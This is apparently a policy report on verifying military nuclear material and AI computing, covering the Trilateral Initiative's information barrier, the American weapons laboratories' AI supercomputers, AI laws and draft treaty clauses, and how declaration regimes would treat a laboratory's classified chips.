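After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more weapons plutonium than they needed, much of it still in the form of warhead components. They wanted to place some of it under IAEA monitoring to show that it would never return to weapons. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for the work, describes the goal in *The Trilateral Initiative* as a system for verifying classified forms of this material "for an indefinite period of time" and in a way that neither country could reverse.

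Normal safeguards were unsuitable because an inspector who weighed a component and measured its composition would learn facts about warhead design that the United States and Russia keep secret. Many inspectors also come from non-nuclear-weapon states, and the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. Shea (2001) explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that one answer was to process the plutonium until it had no secret properties left. But that takes years and is expensive, so the two countries and the IAEA looked for a way to verify components without processing them first.

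They agreed to check a few attributes, or general properties, of whatever was in a sealed container. For plutonium, the machine had to determine whether the container held any, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum.

The measurement would go roughly like this:

1. Staff of the host country place the closed container in a shielded chamber. Inspectors can check its label and seals but cannot see inside.
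2. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container. Each plutonium isotope emits a characteristic pattern, which reveals whether plutonium is present and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240, so the machine checks that the ratio is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1.
3. A second set of detectors counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms often split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. By counting how many neutrons arrive together, the machine can estimate the mass of plutonium-240.
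4. A computer inside the machine combines the two results. If *m* is the mass of plutonium-240 and *r* is its ratio to plutonium-239, the total mass is about *m* × (1 + 1/*r*), ignoring small amounts of other isotopes. With 0.12 kilograms of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, the total is about 2.1 kilograms.
5. The computer compares each result with its threshold and turns on a green or red light for each question. If the agreed minimum were two kilograms, this container would pass.
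6. The machine erases the measurements. Inspectors leave with the colours of the lights and nothing else.

The parts that keep the measurements secret are called the information barrier. They include shielding that blocks stray electronic signals, a computer without permanent storage for the data, and switches that cut the power if someone opens the cabinet. The thresholds must also stay fixed, because inspectors who could measure the same component repeatedly with different minimums could work out its true mass from the yes-or-no answers.

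### Trusting the machine

Both sides have to trust an information barrier, although neither can watch its workings during a measurement. The host worries about a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors worry that the device contains a switch that makes it pass every item.

Each worry makes the other harder to resolve, because the host wants to build the machine, or at least be the last to handle it before it measures anything secret, while the inspectors want to examine it after the host has finished. One remedy is to test the machine on unclassified plutonium whose properties both sides know, with all the data displayed. Another is to build several identical copies and let the inspectors pick one at random to use and another to take apart. A host that had rigged one copy would risk having the inspectors choose it for examination. Neither remedy gives complete certainty, since a well-designed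 switch might respond only to the host's secret signal.

The technology worked in demonstrations. At Los Alamos in August 2000, American specialists showed Russian visitors a system that measured a real weapon component behind an information barrier and displayed only whether it passed each test. Specialists at Sarov, Russia's equivalent of Los Alamos, later built a prototype called AVNG with American support. It combined gamma-ray and neutron measurements as described above. They demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended.

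Between 1999 and 2001 the parties also negotiated a model agreement for this kind of verification, according to Laura Rockwood, then a senior lawyer at the IAEA. Unlike a voluntary offer agreement, it could not let a state withdraw plutonium on notice, because its purpose was to show that warhead material had left the arsenal for good.

Yet neither country ever submitted a classified component to the IAEA. Shea blames politics. The 2000 NPT review conference had called on the parties to complete and implement the initiative, and they had made substantial progress on plans for the first sites. Both countries then elected new leaders, who decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

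This explanation is probably right, but the unfinished technical work made the project easier to stop. In 2002 the IAEA had no approved machine ready to install, and the parties had studied ways to finance the inspections but had not put any into effect. Neither government was legally required to submit its plutonium to inspection or had set itself a deadline, so they could end the project without breaking a promise.

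Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the Trilateral Initiative's model agreement could still serve as a basis for agreements between the IAEA and nuclear-weapon states. According to *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*, research on verification technology has continued, and the US government has been funding several programmes to prepare for future arms control.

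### Secrecy, assurance and adoption

| | Paragraph 14 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Trilateral Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state may hide | The military activity, including the reactor's design | Anything unrelated to chemical weapons | The shape, exact mass and exact composition of a component |
| What it must still show | The quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards | That the suspected violation is not taking place | That each container holds weapons-grade plutonium above a minimum mass |
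| Who can object | The IAEA, on timing, procedures and reporting; China says the board and all member states too | Any member can demand an inspection; three-quarters of the Executive Council can stop it | The IAEA could reject a container that failed or a machine it did not trust |
| Use so far | Australia's talks were unfinished in June 2026; Brazil and South Korea also negotiating | In force, but no challenge inspection in the first 25 years | Demonstrated, never put to use |

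Managed access exposes the most information, because inspectors walk through the site, see its layout and may notice something that the staff forgot to cover. An information barrier reveals much less when it works, but a flaw in the machine could reveal a design secret without anyone noticing. Paragraph 14 protects the state's secrets best, because the IAEA may not ask for classified knowledge of the submarine.

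The three arrangements rank differently on assurance. Only the challenge inspection can test a suspicion about a place that the state never declared. The Trilateral machine would have confirmed that a particular container held weapons plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from a dismantled warhead or that the country had no more of it elsewhere. That was enough for its purpose of keeping the submitted material out of weapons. Under Paragraph 14 alone, the state provides figures and later returns the material to safeguards, but the gap in between could last as long as a reactor core, which is around three decades in some submarines. Australia has promised extra measures to try to fill that gap.

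Challenge inspections, the Trilateral Initiative and paragraph 14 all require more of the state than Article 1.b of the US Additional Protocol does, but none has yet been fully tested in practice at a secret military site. A challenge inspection needs a government willing to make a public accusation, and the Trilateral Initiative needed two governments to submit their plutonium voluntarily. Paragraph 14 is the most likely to be used, because Australia, Brazil and South Korea cannot properly take their fuel out of safeguards until they have an arrangement with the IAEA, which gives the agency some bargaining power.

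## What AI computing do the weapons laboratories have?

The three American weapons laboratories have about 55,000 of the chips that an AI declaration regime would count. Most are in one machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore. The total is probably less than one percent of the AI compute in the United States. The laboratories publish the size of most of these machines, including those that do secret work, so they mainly keep secret what the machines calculate.

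### El Capitan and its relatives

El Capitan has 11,520 nodes, or linked computers, each with four AMD MI300A chips. An MI300A combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's user guide lists 46,080 chips in total, but the laboratory's overview of its facilities lists 43,808.

El Capitan's main purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons so that the government can certify the stockpile without test explosions. Livermore also planned to use it for AI assistants "trained on classified data", according to the Livermore Valley Chamber of Commerce's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's El Capitan verified as the world's fastest supercomputer*.

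*El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes how Livermore first let users onto El Capitan through an unclassified network in 2024. Staff tested the hardware there and ran unclassified programs, including a wind tunnel simulation. In March 2025 they moved the whole system to the classified network. A declaration written that January would have described an unclassified computer and been out of date by April.

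Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reserves a smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, for unclassified work. Tuolumne has 4,608 MI300As. The laboratory's list of systems also includes rzAdams, with 512 MI300As, and two small clusters, Matrix and RZVector, with 184 Nvidia H100s between them. These three systems are also unclassified, but access to them is limited.

Sandia's largest machine related to El Capitan is El Dorado, which has 1,536 MI300As. Engineers use it mainly to prepare their programs for El Capitan, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia's El Dorado supercomputer ranked 20th fastest in world* (2024). A newer machine, Cronus, has 128 Nvidia H200s and opened to all Sandia staff in May 2026. Sandia Lab News' *Inside Cronus, the hybrid supercomputer built for AI and ModSim* (2026) reports that most of the laboratory's computing still goes to modelling and simulation, but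 that demand for training and running AI models is growing. Neither article specifies whether the machine it describes is on a classified network.

### Venado's move

Venado, at Los Alamos, was used for unclassified research for longer. The laboratory installed it in April 2024 with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which pairs a CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. During its first year, researchers used it to study new materials, disease treatment and the resilience of the electricity grid. In 2025 Los Alamos moved it to a classified network, where its uses include research on the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats.

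Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote that the intention "was always to move the machine to a secure network". The weapons programme also helped pay for Venado. In July 2024, three months after the installation, Galen Shipman, a computer scientist at the laboratory, called it "a joint investment" by the weapons and science sides, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024).

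The date of the move is less certain. On 28 August 2025 the laboratory said it had happened "earlier this year". An April 2026 Vox article, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, gives the date as August 2025 and the purpose as using Venado for weapons research.

An inspector who visited Venado in its first year would have found a computer used for unclassified science. Its later move to a classified network changed the data and the users' clearances but not the chips. A reactor can also change purpose, as those at Watts Bar did, but only after workers load it with tritium-producing rods.

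Los Alamos National Laboratory plans to run one of its next machines, Mission, "exclusively in the classified space", where it will replace an older machine called Crossroads. Another, Vision, is for fundamental science such as energy and biomedical research. A third, smaller system, Veritas, will serve the laboratory's own research programme. If Vision stays on an open network, Los Alamos will again have a large AI machine that it could show to outsiders, but Venado's history is a reason not to assume that Vision will stay there.

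The first part of Mission, called Starlight, was due in late 2026, with full deployment of Mission and Vision following in 2027 and 2028, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). Starlight has two racks of 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs each, 144 in all. The laboratory expects each GPU to have over 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's, which would give Starlight about two-thirds of Venado's AI performance. That ratio may overstate the new chips' advantage, because manufacturers often quote AI performance in a less precise number format that newer chips handle especially fast. Nvidia gives the number of standalone processors in the full Mission system (2,300) but not the number of GPUs, so the system's size in H100-equivalents is unknown.

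### Commercial models on classified machines

Venado runs OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that was among the company's best when Los Alamos National Laboratory installed it. In January 2025, OpenAI and the laboratory announced a partnership in which OpenAI would supply its models for national security research and the laboratory would put Venado on a classified network. Researchers from Livermore and Sandia can also use the system. The laboratory's August 2025 announcement does not give the price or the legal terms.

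To run a model on a closed network, a laboratory needs the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which AI companies guard closely. According to the Vox article, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed guards brought model weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. A company can therefore install a leading model on a classified machine without connecting it to the internet, and outsiders would see no network traffic from its use.

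Werner (2025), in *Lawrence Livermore Expands Claude AI Deployment Across National Lab*, reported that Livermore was offering Anthropic's Claude to more than 10,000 staff, but did not describe the service as classified. The arrangement may not have lasted, since the Trump administration later tried to ban Anthropic from government work (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The laboratories also train models themselves. Sandia has its own AI assistant, Atlas, which it runs on its own machines. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025) describes Chandler, a prototype language model that all three laboratories have worked on together. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data. Software then collects the weights, averages them and sends the result back for the next round of training. This lets the laboratories share what the model has learned without sharing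 the data.

Chandler was a pilot project, but its sponsor, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), wants to go further. The NNSA's Si Hammond said that the agency would need to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". Commercial models often answer questions about weapons work badly because their developers never had access to the relevant data. The laboratories therefore have a practical reason to train models inside their secure facilities, as well as run finished ones there.

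### Computers that the laboratories do not own

Much of this work now comes under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI, created by President Trump's executive order in November 2025. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports that the programme received an initial $5 billion in July 2026. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, reports that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects, including some on fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

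Those subjects are mostly civil, but the programme also has a military side. Scoles (2026), in *Genesis is sold as AI for science*, argues that the programme's first public challenges directly concern nuclear weapons. In June 2026 NNSA presented Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it had developed under the programme using AI and supercomputers. A computing project labelled "Genesis Mission" may therefore be civil or military.

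Some of the computing will also take place on Amazon's systems. NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up a cloud service with Amazon Web Services for information up to the level of Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. The service was the first cloud service the agency had authorised for such data across all its sites, and it will host the agency's first Genesis Mission work. The announcement does not name any AI models or give the location of the servers. If the servers are in an Amazon building, weapons work will take place outside the laboratories, and a list of the laboratories' machines will not include those servers.

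The reverse could happen on the Department of Energy's land, where private companies may build data centres for commercial work. In April 2025 the department named 16 possible sites, among them Los Alamos, Sandia and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. That July it picked four to offer to developers first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Savannah River and Oak Ridge, the home of Y-12, both belong to the weapons complex.

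Under these plans the developers would lease the land from the department, pay for the data centres and own them. The main users would be the companies and their customers, although the department could presumably buy computing time like anyone else. A single commercial data centre could hold more chips than all three weapons laboratories, so an exclusion that covered whole sites might keep far more private than government computing out of a declaration.

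### What share of American AI compute is this?

Converting the laboratories' chips to H100-equivalents requires a common measure of speed. The usual one is the peak rate of half-precision arithmetic, which uses 16-bit numbers and is common in AI training. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second, and AMD rates the MI300A at about 981 trillion. On these figures, El Capitan comes to:

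46,080 × 981 ÷ 989 ≈ 45,700 H100-equivalents

Livermore's user guide implies a much lower number, about 18,500 H100-equivalents. It lists El Capitan's half-precision peak as 18,248 quadrillion operations per second, or 396 trillion per chip. The guide does not explain why this differs from the manufacturers' ratings. The table gives both results, but the manufacturers' ratings are probably the better basis for comparison because estimates of commercial computing rely on the same kind of figure.

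| Machine | AI chips | Network | H100-equivalents, manufacturers' ratings | H100-equivalents, Livermore's rating of the MI300A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (Livermore) | 46,080 MI300A | Classified since March 2025 | 45,700 | 18,500 |
| Venado (Los Alamos) | 2,560 Grace Hopper | Classified since 2025 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Tuolumne (Livermore) | 4,608 MI300A | Unclassified | 4,600 | 1,800 |
| rzAdams, Matrix and RZVector (Livermore) | 512 MI300A, 184 H100 | Unclassified | 700 | 400 |
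| El Dorado (Sandia) | 1,536 MI300A | Not stated | 1,500 | 600 |
| Cronus and an H100 cluster (Sandia) | 128 H200, about 256 H100 | Not stated | 400 | 400 |
| Total | About 55,900 | | About 55,000 | About 24,000 |

The count for Sandia's H100 cluster is inferred from TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, which lists 40,960 cores for it. That matches 64 servers with four H100s each. The table leaves out Starlight. It also leaves out older machines, which would change the total only slightly.

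El Capitan and Venado together make up about 87 percent of the total on either rating. If the government excluded only the machines known to be classified, it would still exclude nearly all of the laboratories' AI compute.

Commercial clusters are much larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had about 200,000 AI chips, more than three times as many as the three laboratories combined. Companies have built larger ones since.

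A national total is harder to establish. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in their sample of AI supercomputers. If that proportion holds for all AI chips, the American total was about 11 million H100-equivalents, and the laboratories' share of it was between 0.2 and 0.5 percent. The share has probably fallen since, because companies have been adding chips much faster than the laboratories.

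These percentages cover only the machines in the table. Including the Amazon cloud service would raise them by an unknown amount, and an exclusion for national security in general would also cover the computers of the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

A small share of the national total can still be enough to train a powerful model. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the strongest openly available models of 2024. El Capitan has nearly three times the computing power of those 16,000 chips by the manufacturers' ratings, and slightly more than they have by Livermore's lower rating. However, Livermore would have to interrupt a lot of weapons simulation to train such a model on El Capitan, and companies now train their best models on far more chips than Meta did in 2024.

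### The other four states

The British, French, Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories disclose less than the American ones. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment has publicised a Cray supercomputer, Vulcan, but it uses ordinary processors and would count for little as AI compute. The military branch of France's atomic energy commission has a more relevant machine, EXA1-HE, which contains the same type of Grace Hopper chip as Venado. Russia's laboratory at Sarov announced a supercomputer in 2011 and has published little about its successors. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs Chinese warheads, does not appear to publish an inventory. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the academy had obtained Nvidia and Intel chips despite an American export ban dating from 1997. Other governments could check an American declaration against the laboratories' web pages, but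 for Russia and China they would have to rely mostly on intelligence and records of chip sales.

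## What do AI laws and proposed AI agreements say about military and classified computing?

No international agreement in force appears to oblige governments to declare their AI compute. European AI law has broad military exclusions, but it regulates the uses of AI rather than the ownership of chips. The proposals to require such declarations come from researchers, who disagree about how to treat military computing. The most detailed proposal, a draft treaty on superintelligence, has no military exemption and would cover every supercomputer at the American weapons laboratories.

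### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for selling and using AI systems in the member states. Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, contains two exclusions. The first preserves member states' powers over national security. The second exempts AI systems to the extent that someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Both exclusions cover private contractors as well as defence ministries. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act, with the stated aim of simplifying its implementation.

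The exclusions in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act partly reflect the limits of the EU's powers. *Recital 24* justifies the military exclusion by citing the special character of defence policy and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. The United States, by contrast, had to negotiate its exclusion from IAEA inspections.

The European test depends on an AI system's purpose, while the American test of "direct national security significance" depends on how closely an activity relates to security. The AI Act would not apply to a program that predicts how many meals an army base will need, because its purpose is purely military, although few people would say it has direct national security significance. A language model that a company sells to both hospitals and a weapons laboratory does not have an exclusively military purpose, so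 the Act would still apply to the product and exempt only the laboratory's military use.

The EU exclusion may also be narrower than it looks. An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, argues that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and that other laws may still apply where the Act does not. It adds that a future court ruling could bring the Act's scope into line with earlier case law. The Brill letter rules out any such outside check on the American nuclear exclusion.

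### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The AI convention of the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is also open to countries outside Europe. The United States and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign it. Three paragraphs of Article 3 could keep a weapons laboratory's work outside the convention:

- Paragraph 2 lets a member leave out AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions.
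- Paragraph 3 leaves out research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Paragraph 4 puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention altogether, without conditions.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls paragraph 2 a "blanket exemption". That phrase would suit paragraph 4, but paragraph 2 has conditions. Warhead design is plainly a matter of national defence, so a weapons laboratory would rarely need paragraph 2 for its main work.

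"Related to" is also much wider than "direct". A government could easily argue that Venado's early work on the electricity grid was related to its national security interests, but would find it harder to argue that the work had direct national security significance. The convention does not define national security, so each government will probably judge for itself what its interests are.

### Who has to declare AI compute today?

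These exclusions are weak evidence of how governments would treat a duty to declare chips, because neither text contains one. The closest is the AI Act's requirement that a company notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^25 operations. That requirement applies to the computing used for a single model, so a company with a warehouse full of idle chips would have nothing to report.

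The United States came closer to requiring declarations of the hardware itself. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required the Department of Commerce to make companies and other organisations report any very large computing cluster they owned, including its location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for regular reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

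The order's reporting clause did not mention government laboratories. Whether it covered the weapons laboratories would have been debatable, because the government owns them but private contractors run them. The question was less important because a cluster counted only if it could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, about 101,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. El Capitan has fewer than half that many. Counting operations at lower precision would bring it closer to the threshold or put it above.

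Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that this threshold was probably too high to track compute effectively. They wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligence.

Krawec (2026) notes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that no international regulatory body for AI exists, so there is also no organisation to receive declarations. The American weapons laboratories could therefore stop publishing the size of their machines without breaking any international commitment on AI.

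### A draft treaty that covers every supercomputer

Another MIRI team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China to limit AI training and track the world's AI chips. The team acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

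Articles II and V of the treaty require a government to declare every "covered chip cluster", meaning any connected or neighbouring set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The definition includes "every supercomputer" among its examples. None of the treaty's 15 articles exempts military, classified or government-owned computers.

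Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters and would then update it every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of chips in each cluster, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. A government would also need to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any AI chips. Since Livermore already publishes El Capitan's location, chip type and approximate chip count, the register would reveal little more than serial numbers and technical details.

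Other governments' registers might reveal more. A new Coalition Technical Body would collect them, and Article X forbids it to "filter or withhold" information from the United States or China. The two countries would therefore see each other's full registers. China's would have to include any covered cluster at its weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics.

### Classified training data under the draft treaty

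The treaty's rules on training would be much harder for a weapons laboratory to accept. Article IV bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. For any run above 10^22, the government must provide all the training code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing.

A large machine would reach these thresholds quickly. If El Capitan trained a model as efficiently as the treaty's drafters assume for H100s, it would pass the lower threshold in about four minutes and the higher one in about six hours. Training runs of that size could well use classified data, which NNSA wants the laboratories to train models on.

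Scher and colleagues list classified data among the secrets their rules should protect. The Technical Body's staff would examine the data under supervision, with a log of their access and safeguards against copying, and inspectors could not take any data away. But the staff would still see the data, and if any of them came from non-nuclear-weapon states, showing them warhead data would raise the same NPT problem that the Trilateral Initiative faced with its inspectors.

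The Technical Body could allow exceptions for activities it considered safe. The draft's examples include self-driving vehicles and medical technology but no military work. The United States and China could each veto an exception, so an American weapons laboratory could receive one only if China did not block it.

### Lighter inspections for sensitive sites

Article VII of the treaty requires continuous monitoring of declared clusters. Methods could include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to check the declaration's accuracy. Paragraph 5, the treaty's main concession to secrecy, lets the methods vary by site, depending partly on each site's sensitivity for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and fewer areas open to foreign inspectors.

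The commentary on the article acknowledges that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. It presents paragraph 5 as a compromise, but says inspectors would still need to verify that these centres were not doing dangerous AI work. It adds that other countries might see different treatment as unfair, a complaint that non-nuclear-weapon states have long made about IAEA safeguards.

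If the available methods could not give enough assurance, paragraph 3 would require the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. By contrast, the American nuclear exclusion lets a laboratory refuse access and keep working.

The Technical Body could limit the numerical precision at which chips operate, to separate AI from other work. This might suit weapons laboratories better than other permitted restrictions, because weapons simulations generally need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. A suitable limit might let El Capitan continue its simulations while making it much less useful for AI. However, Livermore also wants to use the machine for AI, so even this limit would interfere with its plans.

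### The veto over challenge inspections

The treaty is weaker on undeclared computers. Any member could request a challenge inspection, and a country would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision to inspect. But the council could order an inspection only by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China.

If China suspected that Los Alamos had an undeclared AI cluster, the United States could therefore block an inspection. Article X does not exclude a council member from decisions about its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the accused state has no vote.

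A refusal could still be dangerous, because Article XII allows members to act against a country when there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. They should normally try measures such as sanctions first, but the article also permits cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The United States could lawfully use its veto, but that would not bar the other members from acting on such evidence.

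Scher and colleagues also hope to find secret computers through sales records. They argue that even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels, so international inspectors could check samples of the records against declarations. This should work fairly well for El Capitan, whose chips came from a large American company, but less well for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably been smuggled into China.

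The paper also outlines milder first steps. In one early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the location and capacity of data centres. The paper does not specify whether these reports would cover military systems.

### Keeping AI away from secret sites

Two other proposals try to prevent the conflict by advising governments to keep AI computers away from sensitive sites and equipment. Scher and Thiergart recommend against building AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, because this could make verification much harder. In a 2025 Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues advise against putting AI facilities next to sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware.

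The advice comes too late for El Capitan and Venado, but it could still influence the Department of Energy's plan to let companies build data centres on its land. A company that built at Savannah River or Oak Ridge would put civil AI chips close to nuclear secrets, which both reports warn against.

Scher and Thiergart also propose that governments declare chips rather than data centres. If governments had to declare every medium-sized or large data centre, they would have to include centres that run classified networks, where they might refuse inspections. Many of those centres have no AI chips, so inspecting them would cause a dispute for no benefit. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that non-AI work uses more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity. Tracking chips from the factory would avoid most of these sites, though it would still lead inspectors to El Capitan.

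Exempting military sites could also help a government hide chips it had failed to declare. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens of megawatts of electricity or more. A government could spread a training run over several small clusters and power them from sources that outsiders already expect to be secret.

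### Checking a computation without seeing it

Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to regulate even very sensitive uses. They therefore look for ways to verify what a computer has done without revealing its data. Their main proposal would work roughly like this:

1. When a laboratory's computer runs a program, its AI chips or special network equipment produce a "cryptographic commitment". This is a short code that fixes what the program and data were without revealing them.
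2. The laboratory sends the program and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there compare the material with the commitment, so the laboratory cannot substitute a harmless program for the one it ran.
4. The same computers test whether the program obeyed the treaty. The inspecting country can keep its tests secret too.
5. The countries learn the results of the tests but do not see each other's data.

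This proposal offers a bargain like that of the Trilateral Initiative's information barrier and has a similar problem of trust. Taking an advanced chip apart to examine it destroys it, so inspectors could never fully check the chips in use. Harack and colleagues consider new network equipment easier to trust because it could use simpler chips that both countries inspect or make together.

The report concludes that countries could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. The prospects for verifying rules on AI inside weapons are much worse, it finds. A computer that designs warheads would fall under the data centre rules because it stays in one place. But the United States would have to send encrypted warhead data to a building that it shared with a rival, and it has never agreed to anything similar for its nuclear secrets.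 The report also suggests research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler method that would keep the most secret data at the laboratory. Inspectors would first watch a computer run an AI model on harmless data, with temporary access to the code, and record measurements such as the computer's power use. Later, the laboratory would run the same model on classified data, and the inspectors would check only that the new measurements matched the earlier ones.

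The inspectors might have to live at the site with limited contact with their home country, because they would have seen valuable code. If the signs stopped matching, the laboratory might have to reveal more. A government might also be able to disguise one kind of work as another, and the earlier experiments on recognising AI work from such signs did not involve anyone trying to deceive the observers.

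### An IAEA comparison without the voluntary offers

Krawec examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and asks whether each could work for AI. One is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear plant itemises all its nuclear material. The AI version would be a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" listing a data centre's chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Such a report would be close to a declaration of AI compute, but Krawec rates its short-term feasibility as low because no central authority could require it.

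The reports would come from AI developers or data centre operators, which the paper describes as private companies. The paper's main text does not discuss military, classified or government-owned AI computing. It mentions voluntary offer agreements but treats the details of the IAEA's various agreements with states as outside its scope. The comparison therefore leaves out the part of the nuclear system that deals with states whose secret weapons work is lawful.

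Krawec considers collecting public information the most feasible tool, and it needs no permission from governments. The IAEA automatically collects news reports, scientific papers, official publications and social media posts about nuclear activities, and its analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build a similar public database for AI. It could include El Capitan and Venado immediately, because the laboratories have described both machines in detail. Much less information is public about the Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories, so a database that relied on public information alone would make the most open country appear to have the most to declare.

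## How would a weapons laboratory's AI computing be treated under each kind of clause?

A weapons laboratory could keep most of its AI computing out of an international declaration if its government wrote the list of declared sites or had an American-style exclusion. The laboratory would have to reveal the size of its classified machines if the government arranged the exclusion with inspectors, or if it declared a total and let inspectors in under managed access. Leaving out one laboratory would do little to weaken an agreement that only counts chips, but it could do much more damage to one that limits AI training, because 40,000 unmonitored chips can train a large model in three months.

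### One laboratory under four clauses

Suppose a weapons laboratory has 55,000 AI chips, each about as fast as an Nvidia H100, which is roughly what the three American laboratories have between them. The laboratory uses 10,000 chips for open science and keeps 40,000 on a classified network. Staff switch the remaining 5,000 between the two, depending on how much weapons work there is. The laboratory's country has joined an AI declaration regime that also forbids training runs above an agreed size.

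Under a clause modelled on Russia's safeguards agreement, the government would list the computers it was willing to show. It would probably list the 10,000 open chips, or perhaps nothing at this site. It could omit the rest without breaking any rule, because it never promised a complete list. If it later wanted to use the open machine for secret work, it could give notice and take the machine off the list.

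Under an American-style exclusion, the government must declare everything except what it decides has direct national security significance. It would withhold the 40,000 classified chips on that ground. If it declared the 5,000 switching chips only in the months when they did open research, the declared total would fall by 5,000 whenever weapons work increased, and a rival could use those changes to track the work. Security officers would probably prefer never to declare them. Even the open chips might go undeclared if they were in the same hall as the classified machine, because the US Department of Energy planned to omit any nuclear activity that it could not open to inspectors. An inspector who read a declaration of 10,000 chips could not tell whether the laboratory had only those chips or more than five times as many.

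An exclusion arranged with the inspectorate would resemble paragraph 14, the rule for submarine fuel. The government would report that it was taking 40,000 chips out of inspection for military use and agree on procedures with the inspectorate. Inspectors could count the chips before they joined the classified network and again when they left it, but could not ask what the chips had calculated. The laboratory would send a dated notice each time the 5,000 chips changed networks. The inspectorate could use the counts and dates to calculate the most computing that might have escaped inspection in any period, but it could not confirm that the laboratory had respected the training limit.

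Under a clause that requires a declared total and managed access, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, the government would declare all 55,000 chips and admit inspectors to every hall after staff had covered anything secret. Random checks would work well for hardware. If the classified machine had 5,000 servers with eight chips each, and the laboratory had secretly put faster chips in 5 percent of the servers, inspectors who opened 50 servers they picked at random would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one with the faster chips.

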